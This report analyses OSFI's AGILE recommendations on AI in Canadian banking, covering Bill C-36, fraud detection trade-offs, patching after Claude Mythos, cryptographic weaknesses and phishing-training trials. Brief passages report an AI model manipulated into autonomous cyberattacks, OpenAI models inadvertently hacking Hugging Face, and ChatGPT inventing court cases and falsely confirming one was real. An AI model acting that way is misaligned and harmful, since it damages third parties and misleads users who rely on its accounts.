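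Federal law may come to match Quebec's and in one respect go further. Bill C-36, introduced on 15 June 2026, would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules. It defines an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement, so a score that an officer reads would count. According to Osler (2026), a law firm, organisations would have to publish a general account of systems whose decisions could have a legal or similarly significant effect on people. A refused loan would probably qualify, since the EU's privacy regulation uses nearly the same phrase and gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example. On request, the lender would have to explain the decision in plain language, including the type and source of the data and the principal factors. The applicant could then respond in writing to an employee able to review the decision.

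The bill also addresses profiling. According to Gittens and colleagues, its definition of personal information expressly includes information an organisation infers about someone. If a lender's model inferred that the applicant was likely to leave Canada, that inference would be personal information too.

| AGILE proposal | Existing duty | Under Bill C-36 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI is in use | Quebec, for fully automated decisions | A general public account, but no notice to each applicant |
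| Explanation of the decision | Quebec, on request, for fully automated decisions | On request, even if AI only assisted |
| Review or redress | Quebec, through an employee; banks, through the complaints process | Written representations to an employee |
| Opting out without losing the product | No general right | No right to object to automated decisions |
| Tiered disclosure | None | Plain language, but no tiers |
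| Inclusion by design | None, though discrimination is illegal | None |

The last three proposals would therefore add the most to the law, and the opt-out would add the most for a customer who distrusts AI. For bank customers outside Quebec, the notice and the explanation would also be new.

Osler reports that under the bill, an organisation that broke the openness rules could face a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever is higher. The sections on explanations and written representations carry no administrative penalty. A bank that published an account of its credit model but ignored the car loan applicant's letter would therefore risk less than one that published nothing. The regulator could order compliance, and the bill includes a wider right to sue, but few people would go to court over a $15,000 loan.

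Consumer and digital rights groups have focused on who would enforce the law. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* welcomes the bill's stronger rights over consent and deletion but objects to moving enforcement from the independent Privacy Commissioner to a new Digital Safety Commission. The commission would report to the minister for AI, who is also responsible for attracting AI investment. OpenMedia's page is a campaign petition, but the conflict of interest it describes is a fair concern, because the commission would have to decide whether lenders using AI explain their decisions well enough.

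Two earlier privacy bills died before becoming law, and Fasken (2026) counts the current bill as the third attempt in six years. Parliament was still debating it in late October, according to Geist's *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280* (2026). *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (Parliament Audit, 2026) reports that Geist, a law professor, does not expect the bill to take effect until about 2030, even if it passes. Until then, bank customers in most of Canada will depend on the bank's willingness to tell them why a model refused them.

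## Innovation: faster adoption and AI as a defence against fraud and cyberattack

Banks need time and money to test models, explain decisions and keep credit officers available. In the Innovation part of AGILE, OSFI and its partners warn firms against taking too long. They recommend an "AI growth mindset", investment in talent and new computer systems, and the use of AI tools against fraud and cyberattack. In the final report's conclusion, they write that "the greatest risk of AI is failing to act decisively", a view they attribute to the workshops.

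The claim comes from the October 2025 workshop on financial stability. According to OSFI and its co-hosts, participants often said that "the biggest risk is not doing enough". They argued that banks that wait may lose customers to competitors that use AI better, and will struggle to stop criminals who use it. Peter Routledge, the superintendent of OSFI, challenged them with the same view, asking whether their institutions were "bold enough to capture value for your customers and shareholders" or were "hiding behind incrementalism" while they waited for a regulator to propose something.

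Bank supervisors rarely urge banks to be bolder, but the challenge was consistent with Routledge's other remarks at the time. In *Speech by Superintendent Peter Routledge at the Economic Club of Canada 2025*, Routledge (2025) warned against the "stability of the graveyard", in which too much fear of financial risk slows the economy. He borrowed the phrase from Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England. But he also called OSFI's own programme of cutting rules "incremental and smart".

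OSFI was also careful with its own use of AI. It blocked its staff from using public AI models because Routledge did not want OSFI's information in them, according to The Canadian Press' *Banking regulator warns of rising risks as geopolitical winds shift* (2025). It then acquired internal models and began trying them with specific supervisory teams, as Insurance Business' *OSFI not thinking of touching AI regulation for now* reports. A bank could sensibly do the same and secure its data before experimenting with AI.

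There is little evidence that inaction is the greatest risk. The workshop's poll on systemic risk did not offer slow adoption as an answer, and nobody published a count of how many participants held this view. The co-hosts wrote in their interim report that moving too slowly "could be just as detrimental" as moving too fast. The final report's conclusion ranks inaction first, but a few lines earlier it describes the risks of inaction and missteps as "equally significant".

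### Where the $298 billion comes from

OSFI and its partners support the economic case with a projection that AI could add $298 billion to Canada's GDP between 2025 and 2035 and an average of 41,500 new jobs a year. Both figures match a study by the consulting firm Deloitte, published in Vector Institute's *New study reveals AI's $100B economic impact across Canada* (2025). The Vector Institute, a non-profit AI research centre in Toronto funded by governments and industry sponsors, commissioned the study.

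The $298 billion is the total gain for the whole economy over the full period, or roughly $30 billion a year. That is about 1% of an economy that Routledge put at $3.2 trillion. OSFI and its partners suggest that financial institutions "could capture much of this potential value creation", but finance produces only 7–8% of Canada's GDP. A proportional share would be $21–24 billion over the period, or a little over $2 billion a year.

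Finance might get more than its proportional share. Another Deloitte study, for the federally funded innovation group Scale AI, identified finance and insurance, manufacturing, and retail as the private industries likely to gain most from generative AI. Deloitte estimated that the three would gain $18 billion over five years with slow adoption and $33 billion with fast adoption, according to *Widespread adoption of AI could significantly boost Canada's GDP and productivity* (Lowey, 2025).

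The difference of $15 billion is more relevant to the argument for faster adoption than the $298 billion, which compares an economy that adopts AI with one that doesn't. The smaller figure comes to $3 billion a year across three large industries. A bank would have to subtract the cost of any mistakes it made by hurrying.

Deloitte's chief economist described the 41,500 as "net new jobs", but the notes to Vector Institute's *The Economic Impact of Public Investment and Growing Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* state that the model does not capture potential job displacement and that the study is not a full cost-benefit analysis. The figure therefore can't offset the job losses that OSFI and its partners warn about elsewhere in the final report.

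Other projections are much higher. The federal government expects its AI strategy to raise GDP by 3%, according to The Star's *Canada says AI strategy will help create 250,000 jobs* (2026). Meta's *AI Forecast to Power a Decade of Economic and Job Growth* (2026) cites research the company commissioned, which put the possible gain at up to 9% by 2035. Estimates this far apart give a bank's board little help in deciding how fast to adopt AI.

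### Hype, haste and who was in the room

OSFI and its partners also warn about "hype-driven deployments" that lack a long-term plan or a measure of success, and about senior leaders who expect too much or want a "quick win". Participants at the security workshop cautioned against treating AI as the next "bright shiny object". Those at the financial crime workshop thought firms should ask how AI could help their business, instead of how to adopt it. A bank could follow this advice by writing down what a tool should achieve, such as cutting fraud losses by 20% within a year, and withdrawing the tool if it falls short.

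Participants' answers suggest that many already found the pace hard to manage. OSFI and its co-hosts report that 60% of participants at the security workshop named AI outpacing risk management among their top three internal hurdles, while only 27% named a limited budget for AI security. At the financial crime workshop, 48% saw cost and resource constraints as the biggest obstacle to adoption.

Cost and security concerns were still slowing banks' adoption of AI a year later. According to *AI finance is here, but scaling hurdles abound* (Reynolds, 2026), banking and technology leaders said in September 2026 that financial institutions had not yet built AI into most of their systems. Stephanie Hazlewood, a senior director at RBC, blamed security concerns and the cost of running models on a massive scale. Michael Pelosi of Cohere, a Toronto AI company, said that an agent able to advise a few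 clients may not be safe or cheap enough to advise millions. Some of what Routledge called incrementalism is probably a reasonable response to these problems.

Many people at the workshops had professional reasons to favour adoption. Technology providers sell AI, and executives who run AI programmes compete for internal budgets. They also know the technology well, so their support deserves some weight. But consumers, who would suffer much of the harm from a bad system, seem to have had few representatives before the last workshop, and no unions appear in the final report's list of participants.

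The Innovation part also advises firms not to hold back on adopting AI because of "misplaced fears about future regulatory actions". By October 2026, OSFI was considering minimum standards for AI, according to Chouiekh, so a bank's earlier worries about new rules would have been reasonable.

### What attackers already do with AI

The strongest argument for adoption is that criminals already use AI. Participants at the financial crime workshop often saw fraudsters as "10 steps ahead", according to Investment Executive. They also noted that an AI-enabled attack costs little to carry out, while detecting it costs an institution far more.

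A deepfake is an AI-generated imitation of a real person's face or voice. Some tools can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, which a criminal may find on social media. The criminal can then call a bank posing as the customer and ask for a new password, or call the bank's IT helpdesk posing as an employee. In a 2024 survey cited in the final report, 91% of financial institutions worldwide were reconsidering systems that verify customers by voice. Criminals who can't build deepfake tools can buy them. AI translation also lets criminals target people whose language they don't speak.

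A synthetic identity combines real and invented details, such as a real identification number with a false name and an AI-generated photograph. Criminals use these identities to open accounts and sometimes to get hired. North Korean operatives used them to get remote jobs at North American firms, where they gained access to internal systems and customer data. An attacker hired by a bank would have a work laptop and login, and would also have a reason to ask colleagues for files.

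AI can also automate a cyberattack by looking for weaknesses, trying to exploit one and adapting if the attempt fails. In 2025 Anthropic reported disrupting a state-sponsored group that had manipulated one of its models into attacking companies and governments autonomously. A presenter at the security workshop warned that one person with AI tools can now cause millions of incidents at once.

When OSFI and its co-hosts asked participants at that workshop for the sector's most acute AI-related cybersecurity challenges, 71% chose social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access), 40% chose deepfake identity fraud, and 33% chose AI-powered attacks on software vulnerabilities. At the financial crime workshop, 89% of participants thought AI would increase fraud more than any other crime.

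Canadian data do not show how much of the rise in fraud is due to AI. *Financial crimes, including money laundering and terror financing, setting new records* (Tuck, 2025) reports that FINTRAC sent police a record 2,700 disclosures in 2024–25 and that its annual report described a huge jump in fraud. FINTRAC's 2026 figure of 8,600 counts subjects of interest, not disclosures, so the two numbers do not show a trend. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre also estimates that 90–95% of fraud goes unreported. If the reported share rose from 5% to 6%, recorded fraud would grow by a fifth even if the actual amount of fraud stayed the same.

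Evidence that AI can break into computer systems grew stronger in 2026. In July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In an August letter, technology companies predicted that AI attacks would become more frequent and complicated, and argued that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. These companies benefit when banks buy AI for defence, but the July incident makes their warning more credible.

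This justifies AI that helps a bank defend itself, but does much less to justify a budgeting assistant or a faster loan agent, which don't stop attacks. OSFI and its partners acknowledge that systems open to the public give attackers more ways in. Some of the best defences also don't need AI. A helpdesk employee who gets a suspicious request by phone can hang up and call the colleague back on a number from the staff directory, which works even if the caller imitated the colleague's voice perfectly.

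### How many honest payments a fraud detector stops

Anomaly detection, the most common AI defence against payment fraud, starts with a record of each customer's normal payments, including their amounts, recipients, devices and times of day. The bank's system then scores every new payment by how far it departs from that record. If the score is above a threshold, the bank holds the payment and checks with the customer.

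Fraud is rare, so even an accurate detector mostly stops honest people. Suppose a bank handles 1 million payments a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly stops 1% of honest payments. Then:

share of stopped payments that are fraudulent = 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) = 8.3%

The bank would stop about 11 legitimate payments for every fraud it caught. It could raise the threshold to bother fewer people, but would then miss more fraud. The numbers in the table below are also invented.

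| Detector | Frauds caught | Honest payments stopped | Fraudulent share of stopped payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| High threshold | 700 | 999 | 41% |
| Better model | 900 | 999 | 47% |

The best threshold depends on the costs of fraud and of stopping honest payments. If the average fraud takes $2,000, the low threshold prevents $400,000 more fraud a month than the high one, but stops 8,991 more honest payments. The low threshold is worth using if stopping each of those payments costs less than about $44 in staff time, lost business and inconvenience. A bank that counts only its own costs will probably set the threshold too low, because customers bear most of the inconvenience. For example, a customer whose rent payment is held for a day may have to pay a late fee, which the bank wouldn't count.

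The third row shows the best case for better AI. A bank that moved from the low threshold to the better model would catch just as much fraud and stop 90% fewer honest payments. OSFI and its partners recommend AI both for catching fraud and for reducing false alarms. To check whether a new model performs this well, a bank would need its false alarm rate as well as its detection rate, and suppliers tend to advertise the detection rate.

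A bank can also reduce the harm from false alarms by asking the customer to confirm a payment in its app, which takes seconds, instead of holding it for a day. This works well against a thief who has stolen a password, but badly when a fraudster has persuaded the customer to send the money, because the customer will confirm it. For these payments, the bank may do better to tell the customer exactly what looks wrong, for example, that the recipient's account opened last week.

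### Suspicious transaction reports

Canadian financial firms must send FINTRAC a report when they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a transaction involves money laundering or terrorist financing. OSFI and its partners recommend automating parts of this process and using AI to find patterns in transactions.

Suppose six seemingly unrelated customers receive dozens of small transfers, and each sends the money on to the same company abroad. No single transfer looks odd, but a model that examines the links between accounts could flag the group. A language model could then collect the account histories, summarise the pattern and draft a report. Because language models sometimes invent details, an investigator would check every figure against the records before deciding whether to file the report.

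The weaknesses FINTRAC finds in its examinations suggest that AI would solve only part of the problem. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described findings that included unreported suspicious transactions and monitoring that missed new risk indicators. AI could help with both, but FINTRAC also found that in many cases the structure of a client's business was unclear or unknown. If the bank never established who owns the company abroad, the language model has no accurate information about the owners to include.

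Automation could also produce too many reports. A bank that can draft a report in two minutes has little reason to leave out a doubtful case, since regulators punish missing reports more readily than unnecessary ones. FINTRAC would then have to search through the extra reports for the useful ones. Participants at the financial crime workshop recommended that firms use AI to catch more crime before they use it to cut costs. Counting the reports that FINTRAC or the police found useful would suit that aim better than counting all reports filed, but the bank would need feedback from FINTRAC to do it.

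### Zero trust, adversarial testing and sandboxes

Older security systems often trust anyone who has logged in to a bank's network. Zero-trust architecture instead checks each request for data or access, even from an employee on an office computer. OSFI and its partners list three of its features: it keeps verifying users after they log in, gives them only the access their work requires, and divides the network into small segments with separate controls.

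These features would limit the damage that the fake employee described above could do. He could open the files for his own project, but not the customer database. If his laptop connected from another country, the system would ask him to prove his identity again. If he infected his laptop with malware, the walls between segments would make it harder for the malware to reach the payment system. He could still steal any file that his job allowed him to read, so the bank would also need to verify his identity before hiring him.

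Zero trust is slow to introduce in a large bank. Some older systems can't check each request, and staff first have to learn which programs need to communicate. A mistake may block a payment process that nobody had documented. A bank could start with the systems that move money and hold the most sensitive data. For a few weeks before enforcing the new rules, it could record the requests they would block.

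In adversarial testing of an AI fraud detector, a team at the bank acts as the attacker and slightly alters fraudulent payments until the detector accepts them. The developers train the detector on these examples, and the team tries again with new ones. A real attacker needs many attempts to find the same weaknesses, so the bank can also limit how many payments one source may try and watch for suspicious series of small variations. The final report recommends all three measures.

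A sandbox is a controlled setting where a firm can try a new system before using it widely. A bank's own sandbox is a separate computer environment, often with copied or synthetic data. A regulatory sandbox also involves the supervisor, and some participants at the financial crime workshop wanted one so that firms could test AI "without fear of penalties". OSFI and its partners recommend sandboxes in the final report, but do not name a regulator to run them or explain whether any rules would be relaxed.

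Britain already has a similar programme, AI Live Testing, run by its conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. Firms try AI systems with real customers, and the regulator's staff help them work out how to test those systems. The first participants included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Such help is useful because, as Nassr and Mueller (2026) report in *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, many firms and evaluators find it hard to explain how a "human in the loop" should work in practice, or to decide what counts as fair enough. They see better supervision under existing rules as a way to allow innovation without losing trust.

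But a small live trial may include too few frauds to show how reliably the detector catches them. If the bank in the payments example tried its new detector on 1% of payments for a month, it would see 10,000 payments but only about ten frauds. It would learn a lot about false alarms, but if the detector caught nine of the ten frauds, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%. The bank could get a better estimate by also running the detector on all payments, without letting it stop any, and waiting to see which ones customers reported as fraud.

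### Mythos and the April 2026 bulletin

About a month after the final report was published, frontier AI made some of its advice look slow. On 29 April 2026, OSFI emailed the chief technology, information security and risk officers of Canada's banks and insurers. It named Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws, and wrote that such models "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation". Reuters obtained the email through an access-to-information request, according to *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials redacted parts of the email, but the bulletin it introduced is public.

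The bulletin concerns the kind of attack that only a third of participants had picked at the security workshop eleven months earlier. Many institutions scan their software for flaws periodically and install patches, the software companies' fixes, on a fixed schedule. This works if attackers need weeks to exploit a new flaw, but if AI lets them do it within hours, they can attack many institutions before the next scheduled update. The final report recommends "cyber hygiene", but none of its actions mentions patching.

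In the bulletin, OSFI suggests that institutions test and install patches faster, more often and on a larger scale, but it sets no deadline in days. It also warns that frequent updates can cause outages. In an invented example of this trade-off, attackers can exploit a flaw in a bank's software two days after the patch comes out, and each round of updates has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage.

| Schedule | Average time to wait and test | Average days exposed | Chance of an outage within a year |
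|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 15 + 5 = 20 days | 18 | 6% |
| Weekly | 3.5 + 2 = 5.5 days | 3.5 | 23% |
| Daily | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 days | 0 | 84% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic for frequent updates, because a small update changes less and is easier to reverse. A bank could lower the risk further by updating a few computers first and the rest an hour later. It could also patch internet-facing systems daily and the rest weekly. For systems that it can't patch immediately, OSFI suggests restricting access and separating them from the rest of the network. None of this helps much against a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch exists. The bank then depends on zero trust, quick detection and good backups.

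OSFI also warns in the bulletin that institutions that do not use AI for defence "could face a widening capability gap". This is a narrower and better-supported version of the claim that inaction is the greatest risk. It concerns specific tasks that people do too slowly, such as sorting alerts and spotting unusual behaviour. A joint statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* similarly urged leaders to use AI to strengthen defence and "not just improve efficiency".

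A bank could use a frontier model to find security flaws in its own systems before attackers do, but it would then have to fix them. If the model found 3,000 flaws and the bank's staff could fix 200 a week, the work would take 15 weeks. The bank would need to work out which flaws an attacker could reach first, and it might get more protection from hiring engineers than from buying a second scanner.

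By October 2026, OSFI had shifted its emphasis further towards controls. It said in that month's risk update that institutions need to strengthen governance, controls and testing as AI improves, The Canadian Press reported.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

Some of the cryptography that protects banks may need replacing rather than patching. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

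*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies did not identify the algorithms and will not publish their methods. This secrecy makes the attacks harder for criminals to copy, but it also keeps banks from knowing which of their own systems are weak. The companies pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that their own switch to new cryptography had been "several years out", but they now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier.

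Banks use cryptography to keep customers' connections private and to prove that a payment instruction or software update is genuine. An attacker who could forge those proofs might make a false update look as if it came from a trusted supplier. Cryptographic verification of internal messages, one of the measures against deepfakes in OSFI's April bulletin, would also fail if it relied on a broken algorithm.

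Private data may be at risk before an attack is practical, because criminals can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. A bank can estimate the danger with a simple comparison:

data is exposed if years it must stay secret + years needed to switch > years until an attack is practical

Suppose customer records must stay secret for ten years, the switch takes four, and an attack becomes practical in eight. The secrecy period and the switch add up to 14 years, which is more than eight, so some data will be exposed. Records sent just before the switch is complete would be readable for the last six of the ten years they must stay secret. If the bank finished the switch in one year, that would fall to three years. The bank can't eliminate the exposure, because someone may already have copied today's records. It should therefore start with the data that must stay secret longest.

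A bank starts by listing every system that uses cryptography, including card machines, cash machines and software from suppliers. It then has to ask each supplier when it will switch to the new methods, replace equipment that can't be updated, and test that the new methods work with other banks' systems. Smaller institutions will mostly have to wait for their suppliers.

OSFI and its partners had anticipated some of this. They warned in the final report that AI could speed up quantum computing and overturn assumptions about cybersecurity, and they recommended that firms track both technologies. The December findings, however, came from mathematics and did not depend on a quantum computer, so a bank that was waiting for quantum hardware to improve before changing its cryptography would have been watching for the wrong development.

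Newer methods are not automatically safe either. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview in July 2026 to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected. But a bank that spends years building one new algorithm into all its software could have to repeat the work if someone breaks that algorithm. The bank would do better to design its systems so that staff can replace an algorithm without rewriting every program that uses it.

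## Learning: training staff, directors and consumers

Banks need people who can replace old cryptography, test models and question what an AI agent has done. In the Learning part of AGILE, OSFI and its partners recommend training at every level of a firm, shared courses for the industry, and lessons for consumers. They say better training against AI-assisted fraud is "urgently needed". But most large experiments on this kind of training have found that its effects are small or fade within months.

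### Too few specialists

OSFI and its co-hosts reported that 42% of participants at the May 2025 security workshop named a shortage of AI talent among their top three internal hurdles to managing AI-related security risks. The shortage ranked fourth of six hurdles, behind the speed of AI's advance, supplier vetting and uncertainty about governance. Only 22% chose low awareness of AI's vulnerabilities. The participants were mostly AI experts, who may overestimate how much their colleagues know. Still, their answers suggest that firms lack specialists more than general awareness, and a course for all staff won't produce specialists.

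Canadian universities educate thousands of AI specialists a year, but OSFI and its partners think there are still too few, especially ones who also know finance. Foreign technology companies pay much more than Canadian banks, and regulators can't match private-sector pay. Some smaller firms have no AI expert, so a credit union without one has to rely on its supplier's assurance that a chatbot works.

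OSFI has the same problem. Chouiekh reported in October 2026 that Routledge thought OSFI had enough staff overall but needed more specialists, and planned to prioritize hiring experts in AI and digital technology. Federal agencies are under pressure to cap their headcount, so OSFI may have to wait for other employees to leave before it can hire these experts. It will need them more once guideline E-23 takes effect, because supervisors will have to judge whether a bank's decisions about its own models are sound or just convenient for the bank.

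To get more AI specialists, OSFI and its partners suggest that firms give intensive AI training to employees with strong analytical skills, then offer them sabbaticals and access to advanced computers so they stay. An analyst who already understands loans may learn machine learning faster than a new graduate learns banking. But a competitor can then hire her away with a higher salary. This gives every firm a reason to train too few people, and small firms lose the most when trained employees leave.

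They also suggest recruiting veterans through the Canadian Forces' transition programmes, because many have security clearances and technical training. That background suits cyber defence better than credit model validation. The final report does not estimate how many specialists any of these measures would supply.

### Courses that go out of date

OSFI and its partners warn of a "learning velocity" mismatch, in which AI has changed by the time a firm finishes writing its course. They recommend short modules, which are easier to replace. A firm could also separate lasting lessons from those that will soon be outdated. For example, advice on spotting unnatural blinking in a fake video may be useless within a year, but the habit of checking a figure against its source will stay useful. The proposed work with universities on their curriculums should probably concentrate on statistics and testing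 rather than current products, because a degree takes years.

An industry consortium would let firms share courses, case studies and lessons learned. Suppose a course costs $200,000 to write and $100,000 a year to keep current. A credit union with 100 employees would pay $3,000 per employee in the first year on its own, but $60 if 50 firms of that size split the cost. Accounts of mistakes would be the most useful material, but firms may not want to share them with competitors. The final report names no host or budget for the consortium. It also recommends expanding joint research centres that train graduate students and publish their findings openly, which would do more to increase the supply of specialists.

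### What each group would learn

The table lists the training that OSFI and its partners propose. They do not say how a firm would know whether the training had worked, so the tests in the last column are this report's own.

| Group | What they would learn | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Directors and executives | What AI means for the business model, risks, strategy and competition | Find the missing risk in a proposed AI strategy |
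| Managers | Enough to judge proposals, allocate money and fit AI into operations | Notice that a supplier gave a fraud detector's catch rate but not its false alarms |
| All staff | Safe use of AI tools, including how to spot invented output and bias | Find planted errors in an AI-written summary |
| Customer-facing staff | AI decisions, well enough to explain them to clients | Explain a sample refusal and how to challenge it |
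| Consumers | How firms use AI and personal data, and how to recognise AI-enabled fraud | Tell a bank's real messages from fakes |

Directors need this knowledge to carry out their oversight role under the Awareness part of AGILE. Attendance records would not show whether they have learned it.

Training customer-facing staff will achieve little if the bank's systems don't show them the reasons for a decision. An employee who sees only "score below limit" can repeat that to a refused applicant or guess at an explanation, and a confident guess could be worse than no explanation.

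OSFI and its partners want consumer education to cover the dangers of AI as well as its benefits, including personalised guidance and easier money management. A bank that sells those services has a reason to dwell on the benefits, so FCAC or a consumer group would be a better author for this material.

### Invented facts in professional work

OSFI and its partners say language models can produce "entirely fabricated information that appears authoritative". They also say that unverified figures, statements and references from these models have caused material errors, but they don't describe a specific case.

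In the best-known case, Mata v. Avianca, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and in June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined the passenger's lawyers US$5,000. The lawyer who had done the research said he had not realised that ChatGPT could make up cases. He had asked it whether one of them was real, and it had answered that it was.

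Basic training would have corrected the lawyer's belief about ChatGPT. It would also have needed to teach him to check against an independent source, since he did try to check. A stronger control would have been a rule requiring someone to open every cited decision in a legal database before the firm files a brief. That would have caught the invented cases even if the lawyer had learned nothing from the training.

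A bank could apply the same rule to credit memos by requiring a link from each figure to the original record. Spot checks are less reliable than they seem. If two of a memo's 20 references are false, a reviewer who checks five at random has only a 45% chance of finding at least one false reference.

### Field trials of phishing training

Phishing uses messages that appear to come from a trusted sender to get passwords, money or access. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks, a method researchers call embedded training.

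In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a randomised trial of phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The trial covered 19,789 employees and eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing emails in 2023. Four groups saw different kinds of training page when they clicked, and a control group saw only an error message. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

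Click rates depended far more on what the email was about. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

Cutting each employee's chance of clicking a phishing link by 1.7 percentage points does little to protect a whole firm, because an attacker may need only one person to click. If a criminal emails 20 employees, each with an independent 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, the chance that at least one clicks is still 82%.

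The effect was small partly because few people read the training. More than half of the sessions lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. UC San Diego Health also required annual security training, but Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had taken it and how often they clicked. A bank should therefore not assume that adding a deepfake module to its annual course will make its staff harder to fool.

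An earlier study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), had worse results. It followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that embedded training did not make them more resilient to phishing and could make them more susceptible. This may be because some employees mistook the training page for a security tool that had just protected them and became overconfident.

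*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), a later study of 4,554 employees, found that a simple warning about the consequences of failing more phishing tests worked at least as well as training pages. It concluded that training helps by reminding people about phishing, not by teaching them anything. Forcing the most susceptible employees to complete the training did not significantly help them.

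The page's content may still make some difference. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 19,341 university employees over 17 campaigns. They estimated that clicking and seeing the training page made people 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click the next time. Pages that explained the emotional tricks in the email, or encouraged people to report such messages, largely removed this effect. The university did not assign training at random, so these estimates depend on statistical adjustments for differences between employees.

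The main evidence in favour of training comes from 20 companies owned by one European group. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports that successful attacks on more than 1,300 employees halved within six months. Anyone who failed a test had to finish a short course before going back to work. But the awareness programme was mandatory for everyone, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The success rate of individual emails also ranged from 0% to 36%, so a run of emails that were easier to spot could have produced much of the improvement.

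### Scenarios instead of deception

According to OSFI and its co-hosts, participants at the security workshop suggested that firms replace deceptive simulations with "engaging scenario-based learning and habit-building", so that staff could prepare for sophisticated attacks without losing trust in their employer. The final report keeps the aim of a "more critical eye" but omits the proposal to drop deceptive simulations.

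The closest trial took place at an American financial technology firm. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, randomly assigned employees to video lectures, to the same lectures followed by interactive exercises, or to no training before the test. In the exercises, employees identified what was suspicious in sample phishing emails. Each employee later received one fake phishing email.

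| Group | Employees | Clicked | Reported the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lectures | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Lectures and exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |
| No training | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. But the control group was small, so the comparison with either trained group has a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points, and the trial can't rule out a benefit as large as the one in San Diego. Training also seemed to reduce clicks on the hardest emails and increase them on easier ones, a pattern that needs testing with a larger control group.

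In San Diego, employees who completed an interactive exercise were about 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who were offered one but did not finish it. People who finish exercises may be more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues saw no such gain among those who finished a static page, which suggests that the exercise itself helped. Practice with scenarios is therefore worth trying, especially if the firm gives people time to finish it.

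If the firm dropped deceptive tests altogether, it would lose its main way of measuring whether the new training had any effect. If the tests work by reminding staff, it would also need to remind them in some other way. The firm could instead keep the tests but tell staff to expect them, never punish a failure, and avoid cruel subjects such as a family emergency, which Rozema and Davis excluded from their trial.

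Firms may get more from teaching people to report suspicious emails than from teaching them never to click. At the financial technology firm, 17 cases drew both a report and a click, and the report came first in 9 of them. In those 9, it typically came about half an hour before the click, so the firm would need software that removes a reported email from every inbox within minutes.

These trials tested emails, while much of AGILE's advice concerns cloned voices and deepfakes of executives. OSFI and its partners want employees to recognise "subtle abnormalities" and question unverified requests from authority figures. Spotting abnormalities will become less useful as fakes improve. In Rozema and Davis's trial, emails with few visible flaws and a plausible subject fooled 15% of recipients, while the easy ones fooled 7%. Calling the executive back, as a helpdesk employee should do with a suspicious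 caller, will stay useful for longer.

### Whether education protects consumers

A short lesson can make people more sceptical of investment offers, at least for a while. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned almost 2,000 American adults to a three-minute video on investment fraud, a text with the same information, or no lesson. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to invest in several offers. The average rating for fraudulent offers was 5.4 without a lesson, 3.2 after the video and 3.0 after the text. Interest in a legitimate offer fell much less.

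Six months later, the effect had disappeared unless people had received a reminder after three months. A bank that runs one fraud awareness week a year would therefore leave its customers without that protection for much of the year. The experiment measured what people said they would do with imaginary money, with no fraudster pressuring them.

Results from actual fraud cases are less encouraging. In September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord used its online banking portal to warn customers over 40 about criminals who phone pretending to be from a bank or the police. Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024), in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, compared 247 fraud victims with 1,200 other customers over the six months before and after the message, and found no significant effect. With so few victims, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Many customers may also have ignored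 the message, whereas Burke and colleagues showed the lesson directly to their participants.

More personal warnings may work better. Jensen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which volunteers phoned past fraud victims. Those who were warned were less likely to fall for a mock scam two or four weeks later. Phoning every customer would be expensive, but a bank could afford to call those who have recently lost money.

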